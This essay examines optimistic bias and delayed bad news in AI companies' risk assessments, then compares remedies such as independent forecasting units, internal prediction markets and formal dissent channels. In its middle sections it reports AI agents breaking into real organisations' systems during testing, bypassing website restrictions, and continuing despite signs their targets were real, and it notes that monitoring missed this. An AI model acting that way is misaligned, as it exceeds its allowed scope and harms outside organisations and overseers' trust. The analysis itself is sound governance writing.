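The old policy had higher thresholds for biological weapons and automated research than the one in the survey. Staff generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to keep governments from stealing any model that crossed these thresholds. Karnofsky thought the company could not do this in the time it was likely to have unless it paused AI development, possibly for years, or did something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed one could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities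 and that safeguards would be strong enough, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

Much of this is credible because an employee who only wanted to protect Anthropic's reputation would not have volunteered it. But Karnofsky was also defending a change he had promoted for about a year, and the change looks better if the old rules were distorting people's judgment. His assurance that the judgments remained reasonable deserves less weight than his description of the pressure, because he is well placed to know that he felt pressure, but people are poor judges of how much it has affected them.

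The pressure Karnofsky described came from a safety rule that worked much like the cutoff in Soviet bonuses. His solution was to make the consequences of an unwelcome finding less severe. Version 3 removed the implied commitment to pause unilaterally, so the people who write a Risk Report can describe a high risk without automatically halting the company's work.

That should make honesty easier, but it also means that an honest warning has less effect. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The reviewers and Karnofsky could both be right, because a company can get more accurate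 reports by removing the penalty for bad news and then fail to act on them.

### Employees who think executives are out of touch

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who described a growing fear about unreleased models in November 2026. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Multiple employees of leading AI companies said executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were.

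The figure of two dozen is for the whole story. Mills did not say how many people thought executives were out of touch, or how many worked at each company. Some of the people she interviewed about the wider debate worked elsewhere. The companies employ thousands of people, and worried or angry employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the story can't show how common the opinion is.

Anonymity makes the employees' statements harder to check but is not a reason to dismiss them, since an employee who criticizes the chief executive on the record may lose their job. The employees also have mixed interests. Those who own shares could lose money if their company stopped releasing models, but a story about models too powerful to release could impress investors, and safety staff could gain resources if executives became more worried.

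"Out of touch" could mean that testers' warnings become weaker on their way to the executives, which would be a failure of reporting. It could also mean that executives receive the warnings in full but are willing to accept more risk than their staff, which better reporting would not change. The public record gives some support to the second reading, because the executives have described the danger in strong terms themselves. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that warned AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

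Both companies responded to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Company spokespeople have an interest in saying such things, but someone could at least check whether the delay happened.

### Bad news that arrived late

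In 2026, models from both companies broke into other organizations' computers during training or testing, and the companies learned of it weeks or months later. These cases mostly show what the companies told outsiders, not what employees told their superiors. But the dates help distinguish hiding a problem from failing to notice it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
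|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April onward | By July 24 | July 27 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September |

An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents a minister released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and test runs, and emailed the agency on September 10. In the email, the team reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

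Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for about the first 54 days of the delay. Its security team then knew for at least 29 days while the Australian government did not, and only this second period could have been concealment.

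OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It has since conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. To its credit, OpenAI reported a breach that the agency had not detected, but it sent the news to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and did not mention the breach.

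No public document shows when Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned of the breach. He may have known and kept quiet, or he may still not have known at least 20 days after OpenAI's security team wrote it down. The second possibility would be better evidence of a weak reporting chain.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia did not read the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it only nine days after OpenAI sent it. Some of that time was spent checking that the weakness was real. Staff at the agency had no reason to protect OpenAI, although they may not have been eager to report a weakness in their own system. A delay of a week or more can evidently happen in a hierarchy without anyone trying to hide the news.

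Anthropic's cases look more clearly like a failure to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into fictional companies on a network that was supposed to be sealed off. The network had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, and neither company knew about the access. In three cases, Claude got into the systems of real organizations, and in one of those cases it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

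Anthropic looked for such cases only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. It began reviewing its 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found all three cases by the next day. This response is hard to reconcile with concealment, because a company that wanted to hide the cases would not have searched for them and then published them a week later. But Anthropic's monitoring deserves serious criticism, because the evidence had been in the company's files since April.

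In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that its earlier search had missed. The case was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The fourth case took place a month before the Risk Report that assessed Opus 4.6. The company had a transcript of an early version of the model breaking into outside systems, but no employee had recognized what was in it, so the report was written without that knowledge. Whether this counts as optimistic bias depends on what "available to the organization" means. It seems fair to count it if a company regularly examines alarming evidence more closely than reassuring evidence, and Anthropic did so at least once that winter. It questioned five employees about their alarming survey answers but had not examined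 a transcript that would have alarmed it more.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raised a similar objection to the August edition. He credited Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, which improved his opinion of the company. But Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would catch widespread misbehavior, and he asked how it could be sure when it had overlooked these break-ins.

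Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the cases. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment problem, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When researchers reran parts of one Claude Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

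Anthropic conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, and blamed its wish to disclose the cases quickly. The first interpretation was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, so this is another optimistic error, although the company corrected it voluntarily. Anthropic had published within a week and later retracted part of what it said. OpenAI waited for a complete account and angered a government. Anthropic's choice was better for the organizations its models had attacked, because they could start repairing their systems sooner.

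### Evidence that bad news gets through

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's testers can deliver bad news that stops a launch.

The decision is weaker evidence about ordinary times because it followed the Hugging Face attack and came within days of the Australian government's complaints, so OpenAI's executives had good reason to want caution. Prendergast's yes-men would have reported more risk then too. A similar result in a calm month, with a rival about to launch, would be stronger evidence.

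An earlier decision at Anthropic comes closer to passing that test. The company had run a trial in which people spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it could have used the trial to argue that the model did not need them. It applied them in May 2025 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling the danger out. The safeguards took a lot of work and sometimes blocked legitimate customers.

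In that case, Anthropic treated a model as if it had scored above a line when it had scored below. With the February survey, the company did the reverse. Opus 4.6 had scored slightly above the line on a research test, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold. Two decisions cannot establish a pattern, and each score was only part of the evidence. But the decisions are what one would expect if a company accepted bad news more easily when it could manage the consequences. Karnofsky considered the 2025 safeguards ambitious but achievable, unlike those the higher thresholds would have required.

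Both companies also publish findings that embarrass them. The organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic probably could have kept quiet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company disclosed more misbehavior by Claude, which had submitted real web forms and worked around websites' restrictions. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. These disclosures make a general policy of concealment less likely, though they do not prove that a company's risk estimates are unbiased.

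### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the risks of their models rather than understate them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would suit it. Others have suspected AI companies of dramatizing the danger to advertise their products, since a model that could threaten the world must also be powerful. Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, made a related complaint, telling Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe was itself a risk. Mistral had its own reasons to object, since it had just received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute.

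Large AI companies do have an incentive to exaggerate risk, since they can afford compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals and investors like to hear that a technology is powerful. But this incentive mostly applies to warnings about AI in general or about future models. A company can say that AI might end civilization without delaying any of its own products, but it risks delaying a release if it says that the model it wants to release next month has crossed a risk threshold.

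A company could exaggerate the danger of AI in general, understate the risk of its next release, and profit from both. An observer who averaged its public statements might think it was balanced. Researchers looking for optimistic bias should therefore focus on specific estimates that would hurt the company if they were higher. Dramatic speeches by executives are hardly evidence against such bias. The best evidence against it is Anthropic's 2025 safeguards and OpenAI's shelved model, because both companies gave something up.

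### Telling pressure from honest error

Anthropic could learn much more by repeating its survey with the changes METR recommended: neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a space to write any percentage. It could also follow up with a random sample of all respondents. If people had misread the question, some of the reassuring answers would rise and some of the alarming ones would fall. If only the alarming answers changed, that would suggest either pressure or a question that people tended to misread in one direction.

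A company could measure pressure directly by copying what Japan's finance ministry did by accident. It would randomly divide its technical staff into two groups and ask both the same question about the same model. One group would answer by name to the team responsible for the release, and the other would answer anonymously to an outside organization. Honest mistakes about the model would affect both groups equally, so if the named group's answers were less alarming on average, that would be evidence that people were softening them. If 30% of employees gave an alarming answer anonymously and 10% did so by name, the company would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both have more than enough employees for this.

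Someone could also ask testers, report drafters and executives to estimate the risk as a percentage before they discuss it with one another. Feynman's analysis of NASA was useful because he had estimates from both engineers and managers. If the testers' figures were too low, the company would need better tests. If the figures fell at each level, the problem would be in the reporting chain. And if executives gave the same figures as their staff but still wanted to release the model, the employees who spoke to Axios would be disagreeing with them about how much risk to accept.

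Four dates would be enough to show where delays occurred after an incident: when it happened, when an employee first recognized it, when the executives heard, and when the company told the people affected. The documents released in Australia give all of these dates for the Medicare breach except when OpenAI's executives heard.

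## Separate forecasting units and internal prediction markets

A company can reduce the pressure on its risk estimates by getting them from an independent forecasting unit, a group that does not answer to the people whose plans depend on the estimates. Governments have set up such units to forecast budgets, and at least one electronics company set one up to forecast sales. Other companies have let hundreds of employees bet on an outcome, so that no single manager controls the estimate.

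### What makes a forecaster independent

Executives can call almost any team independent, so it helps to ask who appoints, pays and promotes the forecasters. If that person is also responsible for the release date, the forecasters have the same reason as anyone else in the reporting chain to guess what the boss thinks. Even complete formal separation can fail, because forecasters who expect to rejoin a product team in two years will want its managers to like them.

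Whoever chooses a forecasting unit's questions can get reassuring answers even if the forecasters are honest. For example, an independent unit asked only whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research might have answered accurately and still missed the earlier danger that METR pointed out.

Forecasters also need to see the raw evidence. A unit that receives only the testers' finished report can check the reasoning in it but can't find a transcript the testers left out. And a good forecast achieves little if the decision-maker can ignore it without giving a reason.

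The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010, compromises on most of these points. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, nominates its leaders, but a parliamentary committee can veto their appointment or dismissal. By law, the OBR has access to government information but may not study policies the government has not adopted. A chancellor who disagrees with its forecast is expected to tell Parliament why.

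In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Its forecasters were still independent, but the chancellor decided when they could publish a forecast. Parliament changed this in 2024 with a law that lets the OBR publish an assessment of major measures even if the chancellor hasn't asked for one.

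### Budget forecasts with and without independent councils

Finance ministries have a motive to be optimistic, because a government that forecasts a shrinking deficit can put off spending cuts and tax rises. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared official forecasts with results in 24 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.28% of GDP one year ahead and 1.90% three years ahead. The bias was larger in the 17 European countries, at 0.52% and 2.4%.

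European governments with deficits tended to forecast that the deficits would soon disappear. For a country with a deficit of 5% of GDP and an economy running at its normal level, Frankel and Schreger's estimates imply an official deficit forecast of about 3.4% for the following year and an actual deficit of about 4.7%.

Euro members are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2016) report in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* that from 1999 to 2007, euro governments "assiduously and inaccurately" avoided forecasting deficits above that limit. Private forecasters, who were not subject to the limit, did not show this bias. Comparing the two can also help identify overoptimism before the result is known, because official forecasts that were especially optimistic compared with private ones were more likely to turn out too optimistic.

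Some countries had an independent institution that produced budget forecasts. In the working-paper version of their 2013 study, *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, Frankel and Schreger report that such an institution reduced the over-optimism of forecasts made while a country was breaking the 3% limit, when the temptation to shade a forecast should be greatest. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with independent fiscal councils made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts.

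These comparisons can't establish that the councils caused the improvement. Governments chose whether to create them, and a government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to do so. Some countries forecast cautiously without a council. In earlier research that Frankel and Schreger review, the UK, Finland and Sweden tended to overestimate their deficits between 1991 and 2004, before the OBR existed. The UK and Sweden were not trying to join the euro, so they had less need to forecast a small deficit. After 1994, Canada went from underestimating its deficits to overestimating them, perhaps to be sure of meeting its balanced-budget target.

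Comparing forecasters within one country avoids some of this difficulty. Research from 2000 cited in the same review found that US administrations forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the independent Congressional Budget Office or the Federal Reserve. National politics and economic shocks can't explain that gap, though differences in staff quality might.

Independence also doesn't prevent honest error. For years after 2010, the OBR expected British productivity growth to recover to near its old rate, and it was repeatedly wrong without any pressure from a chancellor. An AI company's safety unit could likewise be wrong without pressure from management if it used the same weak tests as the product teams.

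### A forecasting group between sales and operations

The best-known company case is a consumer-electronics firm that researchers call Leitax, where the sales, operations and finance departments each made their own forecasts and shared information through spreadsheets and hallway conversations. In *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, Oliva and Watson (2009) found that some biases came from incentives and office politics, while others were unintentional and came from gaps in what each department knew.

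The company created an independent group to manage the forecasting process. Oliva and Watson distinguish such a group from one that makes the forecasts itself. According to INSEAD's *making the crowd wiser*, the group collected every department's information in one shared folder and asked each department to forecast from it. It then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to departments that had been accurate before.

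Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales forecasts 120 units, operations 90 and finance 100. A simple average is 103. If sales forecasts have usually been far too high and get a weight of 0.2, with 0.4 for each of the others, the combined forecast is 100. A sales manager who wants to influence the company's plans now has a reason to be accurate.

By INSEAD's figures, forecast accuracy rose from 58% to 85% and inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million. Oliva and Watson's later article on the company puts the final accuracy at 88%. These gains are large, but they come from one company, with no similar company for comparison. Leitax also changed its data, its procedures and its method of combining forecasts at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much of the gain came from the group's independence. Some of the original bias was unintentional, so it would be wrong to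 credit the whole gain to incentives.

 

Oliva and Watson also warn that the new system will produce new biases. A department could put misleading information in the shared folder to make the others less accurate and raise its own weight. INSEAD adds that the group has to check the data, which is expensive and can cause delays. Protzner studied a beverage company in *Mind the Gap between Demand and Supply*, and there too the potential benefits came from giving the forecast a clear owner and combining departments' forecasts mechanically.

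An AI company would struggle to copy the weights, because catastrophes are too rare to show which team estimates the risk best.

### How trades become a probability

In an internal prediction market, employees trade securities, usually with play money. A security might pay 1 unit if a project finishes on time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.40 then implies a 40% chance that the project will finish on time. An employee who thinks the chance is only 20% expects to profit by selling, which pushes the price down.

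This works badly if nobody wants to take the other side of a trade. Ford therefore used software that always offers a price, based on a formula by Robin Hanson:

price of "yes" = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that employees have bought, and *b* controls how quickly the price moves. Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 0.50. An employee who believes the chance is 20% can buy about 139 "no" shares for 92 units, which lowers the price of "yes" to 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, the shares pay 139, for a profit of 47. If it does, the employee loses the 92. More "no" shares would cost over 0.80 each, and the employee thinks they are worth 0.80, so the employee stops there and the price matches their belief.

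The reward for correcting a price is very small when the event is rare. The employee in the example expects to gain about 19 units, but an employee who correctly lowers a price from 2% to 1% expects to gain about 0.3, which is hardly enough to justify an afternoon's research. An AI company would do better to run markets on questions that will be settled soon and whose outcomes are less certain in advance, such as whether a second team will get a model to pass a particular hacking test by the end of the month.

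### Accuracy at Google, Ford and a third firm

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and a conglomerate that makes basic materials. At Ford, the study compared the market with an expert the company already employed to forecast weekly car sales. At the other two firms, it compared the markets with experts who had helped design the securities, for example by dividing the possible numbers of Gmail users into five equally likely ranges.

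| Market | Expert forecast | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, car sales | Official forecaster | 26% | 14% |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges set by product managers | 27% | 15% |
| Third firm, economic figures | Ranges set by experts | 8% | 4% |
| Third firm, economic figures | Single threshold set by experts | 9% | 5% |

The last column gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is closer to what people usually mean by the size of a mistake. Ford's forecaster was the strongest competitor, because the company used those forecasts to plan production. But that comparison covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. The statistical evidence for Google's result is much stronger, although its product managers may not have put much effort into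 setting the ranges.

Google's markets were also too optimistic. The bias was greatest on questions about whether projects would finish on schedule, where prices for the good outcome were about 24 percentage points too high after allowing for other biases. Prices on questions about demand and product quality showed no statistically significant optimism, and prices on questions about news from outside the company were too pessimistic.

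Google employees may have bet on their own projects to impress management. Those who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet optimistically on it. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found signs of sincere optimism. A 2% rise in Google's share price was associated with market prices for good outcomes that were 3 to 4 points higher, an effect that faded within days. New employees were among the most optimistic. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and new graduates might have mistaken these goals for forecasts.

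Experienced engineers at headquarters made money by betting against the optimism, and the bias had largely disappeared by 2007, when the data end. The published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), still calls it the most notable inefficiency in the markets. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz writes that he found optimism again in a second internal market, which he launched in 2020. Traders apparently learn to correct the bias but have to learn again when a new market starts.

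### Few traders, secrets and unwelcome answers

Markets with few traders can work well. The third firm's market had only 57 participants and about nine trades per question, yet Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias in its prices. An AI company could find 57 people with permission to see its most sensitive test results. But the third firm's questions were almost entirely about outside events, such as commodity prices, which its employees couldn't influence and wouldn't be blamed for. A market on whether a company's own model will pass its safety tests looks more like Google's markets on deadlines, where the optimism was worst.

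Ford's markets on new car features are another warning. Employees bet on whether focus groups would like ideas such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, and prices for features with mixed support were too high even after many trades. The usable data cover only about two weeks, so traders had little time to learn.

Secrecy limits the questions a company can put to an internal prediction market. Google ran markets on more than 60% of its quarterly goals but kept some projects out. It also ran none on the goals most relevant to its share price, because a forecast of a major failure could be inside information. When Schwarz built a prototype for safety measures at Waymo, the self-driving car company, a vice president agreed that it would help divisions share information, but then said this conflicted with the division's goal of restricting information. At an AI company, hundreds of people could learn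 something that only a dozen should know from the price of a security on a model's ability to design a weapon.

Some managers respond well to an unwelcome forecast. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees kept betting that it would fail again. At a company meeting, another executive joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management changed its plans for the role and filled it that quarter.

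Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have had defensible reasons, such as avoiding inside information or already knowing about the problem. They may also have preferred to have no record of the warning.

A market can also fail because its organizers ask the wrong questions. In 2022 Schwarz and Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest about Google's own progress. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realized that executives had needed forecasts about competitors. Employees who worked closely with language models were much less surprised than management, so they had knowledge that the organizers had not asked for.

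### NASA after *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The accident board found that the shuttle program managers responsible for the schedule also funded the safety staff who checked their work. It recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The authority would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

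NASA first gave this authority to selected engineers under its chief engineer. It soon replaced that arrangement with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, which run through its field centers instead of through program managers.

An early test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could wait at the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Because the crew had that option, the two officials did not appeal. *Discovery* returned safely, though that is little evidence of who was right. But the warning had reached the administrator without being softened, and he had to explain why he overruled it, neither of which happened with the engineers' estimates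 before *Challenger*.

Keeping the roles separate proved harder. In 2017, 14 years after the loss of *Columbia*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials in NASA's deep-space exploration program held technical authority while also being responsible for cost and schedule. The independent authority still existed, but this overlap partly recreated the conflict it was supposed to remove. The office recommended that NASA stop combining the roles.

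### Whether any AI company has such a unit

As of late 2026, no frontier AI company has publicly described a unit that meets all the conditions for independence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the company's leadership, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives risk estimates instead of producing them.

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team comes closer. In 2025 Anthropic published the team's critical review of the company's pilot report on sabotage risk. The team had access that outsiders rarely get, but its members were Anthropic employees, and the company has not said that anyone outside management controls their pay or promotion.

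Schwarz reports that a member of Anthropic's technical staff announced in 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". Anthropic does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell whether the market still runs or has ever covered a release.

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has proposed that frontier developers create an internal audit function that would report to the board and check whether the company's risk management works. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, similarly calls for companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk processes are adequate. It gives a head of internal audit as one example. An auditor could discover that a company had followed up on only its alarming survey answers. But auditors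 usually check procedures, and a company can follow every procedure and still estimate a risk at 2% when the evidence warrants 10%.

### One design for a release decision

Suppose a company plans to release a model in four weeks. Its rules require expensive safeguards if there is more than a 20% chance that the model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon.

A board committee that excludes the chief executive appoints a forecasting unit of eight people for single five-year terms. They receive a salary but no company shares, and they can't join a product team for two years after they leave. The committee sets a standard list of questions, and the unit can add its own. Its members see the raw test results and can run their own tests on the model without its safeguards.

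For the first two weeks, the testers and the unit work separately, and each writes down an estimate before seeing the other's. Suppose the testers estimate 10% and the unit 25%. In the third week they exchange evidence. The unit might learn that one alarming result came from a prompt that gave away the answer, and lower its estimate to 12%, or the testers might have no good explanation for the gap. The chief executive can still release the model without the safeguards, but has to answer the unit's estimate in writing, and the board receives both documents while there is still time to stop the release.

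The main drawback of a separate unit is that it has less expertise. Suppose the evidence warrants an estimate of 30%. Testers who know the model well might make random errors of about 5 points but also lower their estimates by 10, for a typical error of about 11 points (√(5² + 10²)). An unbiased but less experienced unit might make random errors of 10 points, which is only slightly better. If the testers lower their estimates by only 5 points, their typical error is about 7, and the company would lose accuracy by relying on the unit alone. With these numbers, the unit is more accurate only if the testers' bias is more than about 8.7 points. The company probably doesn't know how large the bias is, which is a good reason to keep both estimates.

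Recruitment would also be difficult. People who can judge these tests are scarce, and most could earn shares elsewhere worth far more than a salary. Rotating testers through the unit would bring in expertise, but they would judge the work of people they expect to rejoin.

Giving the unit access would let eight more people know about the company's most dangerous findings, and engineers might become less candid if they thought a casual remark would end up in a report to the board. If the release team controls access to the model, it can also weaken the unit by handing over the final version two days before the deadline. The four-week period should therefore start when the unit receives the model.

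A smaller company could adopt the Leitax arrangement by appointing two or three people to run the process without making forecasts themselves. They would write the questions, collect separate estimates from the testers and other qualified staff, and combine them by a rule chosen before anyone saw the results. They would still need to answer to someone outside the release team, because in a close case the choice of rule could determine whether the model is judged to need the safeguards.

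## Recording dissent and protecting those who raise it

A separate forecasting unit needs staff, money and a board that will protect it. A company can get some of the same benefit with fewer resources by letting people already in the reporting chain put their disagreement in writing. A tester who thinks a risk is 10% when the draft lists it as 2% may know the evidence better than a separate unit would. The company has to get the tester's estimate to the person who decides and make sure the tester doesn't suffer for sending it.

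| Device | What goes in | Who must read it | What happens next | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed minority view | A rival conclusion and its reasons | Anyone who reads the report | Usually nothing | Readers stop at the summary |
| Formal objection | A named employee's case against a decision | A manager or panel | A written answer, sometimes an appeal | The answer restates the decision |
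| Anonymous channel | Usually an account of misconduct | An investigator | An inquiry and perhaps a correction | Staff don't trust it, so they don't use it |
| Assigned critic | The best case against a draft | The drafters and the decision-maker | The drafters revise or reply | Everyone knows the critic is playing a part |

An anonymous channel works best for someone who has seen a colleague break a rule. It works less well for a tester who disagrees about a probability, because the technical details in their argument would probably reveal who they are.

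### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, written in about three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small office that answers to the secretary of state, found no "compelling case" for that. The bureau and experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. In an annex, the bureau called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". After the invasion, inspectors found no revived program.

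The main dissent and its reasons appeared prominently at the end of the key judgments. But the public version, released days later, said only that "some" specialists doubted the tubes were for nuclear use, without mentioning that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. A White House official said in 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate. Bush used the uranium claim in his State of the Union address that January, attributing it to the British government.

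The bureau's objections had more effect on its own boss, Colin Powell, the secretary of state. Early in 2003 its analysts checked a draft of the speech he was about to give at the United Nations and marked 38 claims as weak or unsupported. Powell's team removed 28 of them. This time the analysts had objected to particular sentences while Powell could still cut them. He kept the claim about the tubes, though, and attributed the doubts about it to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves".

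The bureau did not, however, dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. People tend to forget printed dissents that turn out to be mistaken, so one famous success is weak evidence of how often dissenters are right.

Few executives who read "we judge the risk to be low" will look for an objection on page 170. Drafters who use probabilities can put the disagreement in the same sentence as the conclusion, which makes it hard to quote one without the other. For example, they can write that eleven assessors put the risk near 2% and four put it near 10%.

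### The Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can use it to write to the department's leaders without going through an ambassador. The secretary's policy planning staff is supposed to acknowledge the message within two working days and send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid retaliation.

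The department has thousands of diplomats, but they have typically sent only four or five dissent messages a year. The messages rarely change policy directly. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for air strikes against the Syrian government. Some of them met with the secretary of state, but the policy did not change.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to urge the department to speed up evacuations. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read the message and responded to it. Kabul fell 33 days after the staff sent it. The channel is meant to carry warnings to the top intact, and it evidently did, but the evacuation was still chaotic.

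For almost two years the department refused to show Congress the message, arguing that diplomats would be less candid if politicians could read what they wrote. That fear is reasonable, but secrecy also protects a poor reply, because nobody outside can compare it with the warning. The officials responsible for a policy can also help write the reply, so it can easily become a polite restatement of the policy.

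The ban on retaliation has not always reassured people. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, lost his post after he and his staff protested in 1971 against US silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. When about a thousand diplomats opposed a travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go".

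### The nuclear regulator's procedure

Since 1980, employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, have been able to file a "differing professional opinion", a written argument that the agency has made a mistake on a technical or policy question. A panel, usually of three people, examines the argument, and the objector can suggest candidates for one seat. A senior manager then decides, and the objector can appeal. The agency also has a quicker procedure for draft documents. An employee can refuse to sign and attach reasons, which the manager who approves the document must answer.

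The agency receives only a few formal opinions in most years, and outright reversals appear uncommon. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that its reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, Peck lost his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running. But the agency published his argument and its answers, so any seismologist could judge both.

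Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, warned in the early 1990s that damaged tubes in steam generators could fail during an accident and let radioactive material escape. He partly succeeded in 2001, when an expert committee concluded that several of his concerns needed more work, but that the agency could keep the repair rules he had criticized. A reactor may run for 40 years or more, so an answer that took about a decade was still useful. An AI company may replace a model within months, so it would have to appoint its panel before any dispute arose and require an answer within days.

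The agency's procedures also protected people imperfectly. In a 2018 internal study, some employees who had used them said their careers had suffered for it. Company lawyers might also object, because a written warning could help someone prove in court that the company knew about a danger.

The procedure is still the best of these models for an AI company, because the objector doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct. An engineer can file an opinion simply because they think a risk is five times higher than the agency estimates.

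### Sincere critics and assigned ones

If nobody volunteers an objection, a manager can appoint someone to make one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested how well this works in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a problem with either a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority or a devil's advocate openly assigned to disagree. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions.

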